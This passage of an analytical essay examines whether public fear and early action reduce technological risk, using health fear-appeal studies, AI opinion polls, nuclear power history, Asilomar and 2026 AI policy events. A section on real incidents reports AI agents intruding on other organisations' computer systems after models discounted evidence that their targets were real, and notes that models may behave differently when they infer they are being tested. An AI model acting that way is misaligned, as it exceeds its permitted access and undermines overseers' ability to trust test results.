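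The work on quantum-resistant codes is the closest thing in computing to early action in the strict sense. Cryptographers began decades before the expected harm, with strong backing from their own field and almost no public fear. They reached their intermediate goal, a set of tested standards, while the threat was still in the future. The work cost little for most of that time because it consisted of designing codes and trying to break them. Replacing equipment all over the world, which is expensive, could wait until there were tested codes to install.

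## What opinion data and experiments show about public fear

Cryptographers began preparing for quantum computers under almost no pressure from public fear. Even so, many campaigners think governments deal with large dangers only when voters are frightened. One of them, Noah Wilson, wants a mass movement for AI safety and argues that "public concern drives government action".

For fear to reduce a technological risk, it has to make people act, their actions have to lead governments to respond, and the response has to work. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. Fear of a German bomb, for example, led scientists and governments to act, but it may have hastened the development of nuclear weapons.

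### Frightening people about their health

Most experiments on fear and action concern health. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message meant to frighten people into following its advice, such as a film about lung cancer that tells smokers to quit. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a frightening message and a comparison group saw a milder one or none. The experimenters then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

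On average, the frightening messages moved people towards the advice by 0.29 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the messages had no effect. The size of the effect varied widely.

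| Message or audience | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Assures people that they can follow the advice or that it works | 0.43 |
| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 |
| Recommends a single act, such as a vaccination | 0.43 |
| Recommends repeated acts, such as exercise | 0.21 |
| University students | 0.34 |
| General public | 0.14 |

The difference between students and the general public could be due to chance. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no additional effect, although this result comes from only 21 samples.

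Psychologists have argued for decades about whether fear appeals work, as *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* recounts. Opponents say that frightened people become defensive and stop listening. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message or audience for which fear backfired on average, but individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes an experiment in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

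These experiments only partly resemble a campaign about a distant technological risk. Hardly anyone can personally prevent an engineered epidemic in the way that a smoker can quit. Campaigners can usually ask people only to support a law, and nobody can assure them that it will work. In the experiments, messages without such an assurance had about half the effect of messages with one. Only thirteen samples dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.45.

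Researchers also measured the effect within a day in about four-fifths of the samples, whereas a campaign about a danger decades away needs support that lasts for years. The few researchers who waited more than two weeks found effects at least as large, but they mostly asked about people's own health.

There is also a gap between what people say and what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its fear appeal did not change how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

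### Frightening people about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three similar experiments on messages about AI, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. Some people saw news headlines about AI destroying humanity, others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a control group saw none. The headlines about AI destroying humanity raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

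The experiments tested a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing. In one experiment, the catastrophe headlines seemed to make present harms look less serious, but the effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this settles the question only for individuals. Talk of extinction might still draw money, experts or regulators away from present harms, even if ordinary readers can worry about both.

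Battiston, Boffa and colleagues came closer to measuring action in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a made-up statement, attributed to a politician, that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Others read an optimistic or a balanced statement, and a control group read no statement. In the control group, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene, and the pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points.

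About 45 percent of the control group said they would sign a petition, and the pessimistic statement did not clearly change that share. Only about 3 percent of all participants went on to sign on the petition website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statement's effect on opinions had disappeared. The statement concerned jobs, so a warning about extinction might work differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect its effect to last longer.

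In a smaller study that used stronger material, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

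Hou and colleagues compared these readers' answers before and after reading, but did not compare them with the answers of people who had read something neutral. They asked different questions about safety testing the second time, which may have caused some of the change in those answers. The result about AI's effect on society is more reliable because the question was the same both times.

Some of the most striking numbers come from the weakest designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk among people at a Harvard talk rose from 50 to 70 percent. But only 89 people answered, they had chosen to come, and there was no control group. Wilson asked 100 people, 20 of them friends and family, to read short texts about AI risk, and 79 percent said their concern had increased. But he asked them directly how the text had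 affected them, which makes it easy to give the answer they think he wants.

Campaigners might be more effective if they warned about dangers to people's everyday lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises most when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement. This is awkward for people worried about extinction, because voters who fear for their jobs may demand laws that protect jobs and do little about anything else.

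### How worried Americans say they are

Large polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

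Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of adults were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fifty-two percent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more worried about AI agents acting on their own. In a Pew survey, 52 percent said they were more concerned than excited about AI (TechSpot, *Pew survey*).

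People answering a poll don't have to act on their answers, and the pollster has raised the subject. In a 2023 survey that Wilson cites, 22 percent of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within fifty years, yet 72 percent worried little or not at all about AI. Worry has probably grown since then, but later polls asked different questions, so we can't measure by how much.

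The wording of a question matters even more when it concerns policy. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Asked about a local data centre with no rules specific to AI, 57 percent wanted to ban it, but support for a ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. The institute campaigns for such safeguards, but its result agrees with Quinnipiac's. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

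*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared uncontrollable AI were more likely to think current rules were too weak. This correlation doesn't show whether fear caused that view, because a general distrust of governments and companies might explain both.

### Does policy follow opinion?

In 1983 the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro published a study of 357 changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large. That is higher than the half we would expect by chance, but it doesn't prove that opinion caused the policy changes, because the same event can change the minds of both voters and officials.

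Martin Gilens and Page were more pessimistic in a 2014 study of 1,779 proposed policy changes. Even when 80 percent of Americans favoured a change, they got it only about 43 percent of the time. Once the researchers accounted for what wealthy people and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's wishes had almost no separate influence. Critics replied that the middle class and the wealthy agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes counted. Even so, the 43 percent figure suggests that a large majority in the polls is often not enough to change policy.

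AI policy currently illustrates the gap. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears losing ground to China, although 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. They have no obvious alternative, since about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. Battiston and colleagues found that parties in Europe and America had hardly mentioned AI in their programmes, perhaps because, as their experiment suggests, a politician who raises the subject can change what voters say they want but may not get them to act on it. Their data end before the 2026 American elections, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in some of those races.

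Politicians also influence public opinion. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz compared interviews with the same voters at different times and found that many first chose a politician and then adopted that politician's views on policy. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans now say AI is developing too fast. Some Republicans may hold their view because Trump does, or he may be responding to them. A single poll can't distinguish these possibilities, but repeated interviews with the same people could.

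### Laws after a disaster

Fear seems to have the most influence just after a shock. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews with people in and around the American government to explain why some proposals suddenly succeed. He described a "policy window", a short period when officials recognise a problem and the politics are favourable, and argued that the opportunity passes if nobody has a proposal ready.

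Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating American drug companies since 1959, mainly over their prices, but by the summer of 1962 his drug bill looked weak. That July, newspapers reported that thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe, had caused thousands of babies to be born with severely deformed limbs. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the American market. Congress passed a much stronger law that October.

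The 1962 law's main new requirement was that companies prove their drugs effective, but thalidomide was an effective sedative. Its problem was safety, which a 1938 law already covered. Congress had passed that law after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, and Kelsey had used it to hold thalidomide back. Public alarm therefore explains why Congress acted in 1962, but much of what it passed came from earlier work by Kefauver and his allies.

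One of the better arguments for acting early on a danger that few people fear yet is that experts can work out a proposal in advance and have it ready when people become alarmed. It is hard to say how often this succeeds. Kingdon's interviews can show how officials thought but not how many disasters pass without a new law, and writers on the subject tend to choose disasters that led to one.

### What makes a risk frightening

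If fear influences policy, it matters whether people fear the right things. The psychologist Paul Slovic summarised a decade of research on this in *Perception of Risk* (1987). In one study, he and his colleagues asked groups of people in Oregon and experts in risk assessment from around the country to rank thirty activities and technologies from most to least risky.

| | Members of the League of Women Voters | College students | Experts |
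|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity causes in a year. The other groups' rankings did not, though large errors in their estimates of deaths were not the reason. Both the students and the League members gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year but still ranked it the riskiest, because they were thinking about how bad a disastrous year could be.

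Slovic then asked people to rate many hazards on qualities such as how new or how controllable they seemed. The answers fell into two main groups. He called one "dread", which covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair to the people exposed. The other covers hazards that seem new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. Nuclear power rated high on both. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

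The samples were small, with forty League members, thirty students and fifteen experts. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later objected that Slovic had analysed each group's average ratings, which hides disagreement within the group. When Sjöberg analysed individuals' ratings, dread and unfamiliarity explained only about a fifth of the differences in how risky they thought something was.

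Slovic's method also provides little evidence about which dangers people will notice, because he chose the dangers they rated. Even a frightening danger may not get people's attention. The public barely reacted to the warning about mirror bacteria, which would be catastrophic, uncontrollable and entirely new.

Dread is partly reasonable. Slovic wrote that there is "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes. A count of past deaths doesn't measure the risk of a disaster that has not happened yet, and people can reasonably care whether those who bear a risk agreed to it. But when fear depends on dread, people can ignore a familiar danger that kills more of them.

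### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of public fear restricting a technology. Protest was already strong before the first famous accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 people who had occupied the site of two planned reactors at Seabrook, New Hampshire. The meltdown killed nobody, and most studies found that it released too little radiation to have caused many cancers, if any. But the accident turned many more Americans against nuclear power, and regulators demanded new equipment, better operator training and detailed evacuation plans for nearby towns.

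The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 was far worse. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months. A group of United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed, though some estimates are much higher. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and the country closed its last reactors by 1990.

Seabrook shows how the two accidents could affect a single plant. Its first reactor was complete in 1986, but the new rules required an evacuation plan. Part of the evacuation zone lay in Massachusetts, whose governor refused to submit a plan, citing Chernobyl. The reactor did not begin commercial operation until 1990. By then its main owner had gone bankrupt and the builders had abandoned the second reactor.

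AI Impacts attributes much of the decline of American nuclear power to public outcry and the rules that followed, and says that safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. It adds that building fewer plants also gave the industry fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity had cut costs by roughly the same percentage. AI Impacts warns that it is less confident in this account than its wording suggests.

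The timing suggests that fear was only part of the reason American utilities ordered fewer reactors. They ordered about forty in 1973 and only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and by then they had cancelled dozens of earlier orders. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than they had expected, so they needed fewer plants of any kind. Borrowing also became very expensive, and by the end of 1980 banks were charging even their best customers more than 20 percent interest.

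The effects of stricter rules and interest rates are hard to separate because each made the other worse. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion to build a reactor, in equal amounts at the start of each year, and repays everything when the reactor opens.

| Time to build | Debt at 5 percent interest | Debt at 12 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.19 billion | $1.51 billion |
| 12 years | $1.39 billion | $2.25 billion |

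Extending construction from six years to twelve adds $0.20 billion at the lower interest rate. Raising the interest rate adds $0.32 billion if construction takes six years. Doing both adds $1.06 billion, about twice the sum of the separate increases. About half of the increase therefore comes from the combination of longer construction and higher interest, and we can't attribute that half to protesters and regulators alone or to banks alone.

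### Safer reactors and dirtier air

Public fear made reactors safer. Nine months after Three Mile Island, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because they knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Unplanned shutdowns became much rarer, and no American reactor has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since. The average American reactor produced less than 60 percent of its possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, although better management and competition also contributed to that increase.

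The harm done by the fear depends on which fuel replaced nuclear power. When regulators stepped up inspections after Three Mile Island, the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had to shut down two large nuclear plants in 1985 and used more coal. The economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that babies born in the places where pollution rose most weighed about 134 grams less on average. In 2019 Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly through air pollution from coal. Both studies come much closer than a count of cancelled plants to measuring how outcomes would have differed had the reactors kept running.

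When fear stops a nuclear reactor, the effect on deaths depends heavily on which fuel replaces it. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that European power stations caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 3 from gas and fewer than 0.1 from nuclear power. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If fear alone had stopped ten such reactors and coal had replaced them for thirty years, the coal would have killed roughly 60,000 people. That is fifteen times the United Nations estimate of deaths from Chernobyl, so stopping the reactors would have saved lives only if they would otherwise have caused more than fifteen such accidents.

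If gas had replaced the missing nuclear power, the figure would be about 7,000 deaths, fewer than two such accidents would cause. If nobody had needed the electricity, there would have been no deaths to weigh against the benefit. Chernobyl also forced more than 300,000 people to leave their homes, which a count of deaths leaves out. In the United States, gas replaced little of the missing nuclear power at first. Electricity production from coal nearly doubled between 1973 and 1990, so the fear of nuclear accidents probably caused more deaths there than it prevented, even though it made the remaining reactors safer.

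## How far the lessons carry over to AI

AI has little in common with a reactor or a bomb, though writers on AI cite Szilárd's secrecy, Asilomar and the regulation of nuclear reactors as guides to what people should do now. Also, when Sinick and Grace studied these cases, most people thought dangerous AI was decades away, and many people who build AI no longer think so.

### Sinick's six criteria

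In 2013 Sinick and Muehlhauser asked how well governments would handle the arrival of AI as capable as people. According to MIRI, they wanted past cases that shared six features with it:

- The threat may arrive at an unpredictable time.
- The world may have very little experience of it.
- A good outcome may require cooperation among many countries.
- Preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance.
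- Officials have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
- The outcome affects the whole world.

Sinick thought climate change a poor match for AI, mainly because its harm falls on poor people in poor countries rather than on officials. He also expected it to do much less damage than AI might. Smallpox was eradicated through successful cooperation, but it was a familiar disease, thousands of years old.

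The financial crisis of 2008 was the closest parallel to AI. It hurt many powerful people, yet they failed to prevent it. Leading officials had dismissed warnings from Brooksley Born, a regulator, and some of the dangers were no agency's responsibility. Sinick took this as a small reason to expect governments to handle AI badly, though he based his view on a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder.

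The criterion about officials' personal reasons now looks too simple. In September 2026, President Trump rejected calls to slow AI down because "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, 2026). An official who fears a rival's victory more than an accident has a personal reason to hurry. Bankers were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis. In July 2007, the head of Citigroup said that as long as the music was playing, his bank had to get up and dance. This makes the crisis a closer match for AI than Sinick realised.

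His reason for setting climate change aside is weaker. Even if AI could do far more damage, governments may treat the two problems alike, because they respond to the benefits and harms they see at the time. In both cases, the benefits of carrying on are immediate and the worst harm is uncertain.

### Forty-three attempts to learn from the bomb

Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She found 43, which dealt with four problems.

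| Problem | Nuclear precedent | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development | Szilárd, the Manhattan Project, the Baruch Plan | Don't leave safety work until the end, because secrets leak |
| Security strategy | Deterrence and the arms race | Rivals might deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects |
| International agreements | The IAEA and arms treaties | Control advanced chips as governments control uranium |
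| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear plants | Make developers show that a risk is below a set limit |

Critics object that AI is too different from earlier technologies for the lessons to carry over. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and it changes quickly. Inspectors would struggle to check what people do with it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Glaser (2025) noted that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology. The equipment was often bulky, and people could to some extent distinguish civilian from military uses. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) advised policymakers to develop norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock AI down.

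Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without supplying a model to copy. It can give people terms for describing a rivalry, show them what fails, and make ambitious proposals respectable. She argues that even the differences can help, because they can show that a policy that worked for uranium would not work for software.

A past failure is a useful warning for AI only when its cause also exists for AI. Ord's lesson about leaks applies because spies can steal from an AI company too. It may apply more strongly, because a thief who copies a finished AI model needs only enough chips to run it. The failure of the Baruch Plan is also partly relevant, since governments distrust a proposal that preserves a rival's lead, whatever the technology. The success of nuclear inspections is less relevant, because it depended on a rare material that inspectors could measure.

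A historical precedent can make a bold proposal for AI respectable even if AI is nothing like the earlier technology, but it doesn't show whether the proposal is good. People who want international control of AI cite the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, and people who want a government crash programme cite the Manhattan Project.

Hatz also left out works that discussed the comparison without recommending anything, so her sample consists largely of works by people who had found nuclear history useful. The sample shows how they used that history, but not whether it improved their advice.

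### Berger's features in 2015 and 2026

Berger's six features of an unpromising effort described AI safety work well when Grace published her studies. They describe it much less well now.

| Feature | Around 2015 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Nobody had built a general AI system | Such systems are in wide use, but people have no experience of losing control of one for good |
| Low scientific concern | Few leading researchers were publicly worried | Many are, though they disagree about the size of the risk |
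| Complex prediction | A long argument about machines that did not exist | Still an argument, but people have observed some of its steps |
| Narrow solution | Much of the work was theory about future machines | Much of the work also improves current products, but a pause would not |
| Little feedback | Almost none | Plenty about small failures, none about an irreversible one |
| Early action | Researchers expected human-level AI in decades | Some builders expect the danger within years |

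In 2013 people had to guess what a general AI system would look like. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, one participant thought the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Safety researchers would never choose such a design, and Muehlhauser's institute, MIRI, thought it had to start technical work before anyone built one. The guess was right about machine learning, although today's systems rely more on single large models than on a patchwork of small ones.

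The early technical work was narrow in Berger's sense. MIRI studied the mathematics of idealised reasoners, which would have been of little use if advanced AI had proved safe or impossible. In about 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, drew on MIRI's agenda for a broader list of research questions. Companies now need some of the same research for ordinary business, since customers don't want an AI agent that ignores instructions.

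The prediction also involves less guesswork. AI systems have acted against their developers' wishes in the real world, and AI already helps write the software for its successors. It is still uncertain whether AI that improves itself would advance so fast that people lost control of it. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether and when this might happen.

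### From a fringe concern to a petition

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A few experts disagreed, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook and helped with the Future of Life Institute's research list. Sam Altman, an investor who co-founded OpenAI that December, called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

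Many researchers preferred not to think about such questions. Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen people in AI and biotechnology, most of them senior, for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*. One AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". Another thought most people doing technical AI research would oppose any governance of it. Nathan and Hyams point out that this makes Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the people best placed to change a technology early are often the least interested in doing so.

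Public statements became much more common after 2022. In 2023 hundreds of experts and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to slow automated AI research if necessary.

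Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is over (quoted in Zeteo, *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). Researchers at several companies then gave similar warnings. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a widely used method of training AI from human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

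Surveys are a better guide to the whole field than public statements, because the people who speak out are not a representative sample. In Grace's 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

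Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he says that many of the questions assumed the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe. Grace invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 answered, so the results may overstate concern if worried researchers were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds that critics have misunderstood her methods and underestimated how robust they are. Even if researchers are less worried on average than the results suggest, the survey shows that concern is no longer confined to a fringe.

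*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Scientists' lack of concern, the second feature on Berger's list, has largely disappeared.

### Feedback from real incidents

Hendrix reports that AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' computer systems in 2026. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It was testing its models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their targets were real and carried on. Anthropic called their behaviour reckless but found no attempt to conceal it.

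The biologists at Asilomar had no such feedback, because none of their organisms had harmed anyone. AI companies have now seen a safeguard fail and a model misjudge its situation, and neither incident killed anyone. They can correct both problems and test again, much as reactor operators did after Three Mile Island.

Feedback on small failures is a weak guide to rare ones, however. Suppose a company runs a model 1,000 times without a serious failure. A model that fails in 0.3 percent of runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of producing that result (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the company can't confidently rule out a rate that would produce 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. Anthropic's models acted as they did partly because they inferred that they were in a test, so a model's behavior can depend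 heavily on what it infers about its situation.

AI Impacts asked whether people preparing for advanced AI would get the feedback that most other planners get. They do for many dangers that build up gradually or can recur, but Berger's fifth feature still applies to an irreversible loss of control.

### The Asilomar AI principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers and others to the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975. The meeting was a sequel to one in Puerto Rico two years earlier, according to CSER (2017), a research centre at Cambridge University that took part. The participants drew up voluntary principles, and the institute kept the 23 that at least 90 percent of participants supported. One principle was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that planning and care should be in proportion to how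 profoundly advanced AI might change life on Earth.

Thousands of people signed the principles, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) notes that the principles influenced later statements on AI ethics but were often vague. For example, it is hard to say what would break a promise to have a "healthy exchange" with policymakers.

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter citing the Asilomar AI Principles and asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading companies did not pause.

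The biologists stopped their work first and then wrote the rules that let them restart. The AI researchers agreed on principles while their work continued, so they had no reason to settle the details. The biologists also had NIH, which made their recommendations a condition of its grants within about sixteen months. Nobody had that kind of power over AI companies, which raised their money from investors.

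Blue and Hogan quote Berg's 2008 warning that it would "simply be too late" for this approach once company scientists dominated a field. But he may have overstated the problem, because the biotechnology companies of the 1970s followed NIH's guidelines more strictly than most universities did. Unlike the AI companies of 2017, they had clear rules from a public agency to follow.

Blue and Hogan object instead that the principles drew attention to speculative dangers in the distant future and away from present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They also argue that the organisers excluded leading critics, a fair complaint that others made about the 1975 conference too. Their description of the dangers as distant is already outdated, since many researchers now expect those dangers within the next few years.

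### Keeping code-breaking methods secret

On 2 December 2026 the American government warned that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries. Their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models and reported them to the government. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods and have not named the affected codes, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

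Reports conflict about the government's role. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, partly for fear that China would steal it, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, has disputed reports that it requested a pause.

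American physicists withheld their fission results in 1940 for similar reasons. In both cases, more than one group had made the same discovery within a short time, so others could probably make it too. Secrecy could therefore only delay a rival. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

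The delay is more useful this time because there is a defence, whereas no precaution could protect a city from an atomic bomb. Organisations can switch to the codes that NIST published in 2024, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their deadline for switching, which was several years away, to the first half of 2027.

This is strong evidence for early action. Cryptographers developed those codes to resist quantum computers, but they now also protect against a danger that few of the cryptographers had in mind when they started. If they had waited until a large quantum computer looked close, organisations would have no tested codes to switch to. The companies report that their findings do not affect NIST's standards.

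Flerov realised the physicists were hiding something when he noticed that their articles were missing. The companies have instead told everyone that there is something to find, which may encourage other code-breakers to look. They could hardly have avoided this, because thousands of organisations will not replace their systems quickly without being told why.

Outsiders can't check how serious the problem is. The Rupture Brief notes that three federal agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA on its own described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In 1946 General Groves could dismiss his critics as uninformed because he controlled the secret facts about Soviet uranium. The committee that controlled fission papers in 1940 handled this better by letting a few other researchers read them. A similar group of independent cryptographers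 could now check the companies' claims without revealing their methods.

### Three international proposals

Governments and the United Nations put forward three proposals in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

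Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). At the end of the month the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will pursue it while leading the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

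The signatories of the Paris Call accepted obligations that demanded little of them, as the United States did when it gave up biological weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues, by contrast, that preventing extinction would require all relevant governments and companies to halt together. Such a halt would be as demanding as the Baruch Plan. One expert thought slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War arms treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

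Verification is again the main technical problem. A large data centre is easy to spot because it needs a lot of power and cooling, but an outsider can't easily see whether its operator is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous new system. An inspector looking for biological weapons in a vaccine plant would face the same difficulty.

A more hopeful study by Baker, included in Hatz's review, argues that if countries tracked advanced chips and developed verification methods in advance, they could verify limits on AI about as well as they verified some nuclear agreements. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Controls on chips also can't recall a finished model that somebody has copied.

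The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for this kind of preparation. If Kingdon is right that policy windows are short, governments will need a tested way to check compliance before an accident makes them want an agreement. The technical work that the 2026 proposals start may matter more than the promises in them.

### Experts who can't act alone

Expert backing helped most when the experts themselves controlled the dangerous activity, so it helps less with AI. The warning about AI has far more support than Szilárd had in 1939, but the supporters' employers decide what to build. In 1974, biologists announced that they would stop the experiments that worried them. The AI employees instead asked a government for help, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

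The signers may have more power than they think. Only a few companies can build the most advanced systems, and those companies depend on a few highly skilled people. If the chief scientists among the signers refused to continue, they could probably achieve more than any petition. Physicists had similar power in 1940 and used it within weeks, but their agreement to stop publishing needed to cover only American laboratories because British and French scientists had already stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI have pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", so a refusal in California might hand the lead to someone else, as Joliot-Curie feared in 1939.

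### Fear of AI and fear of rivals

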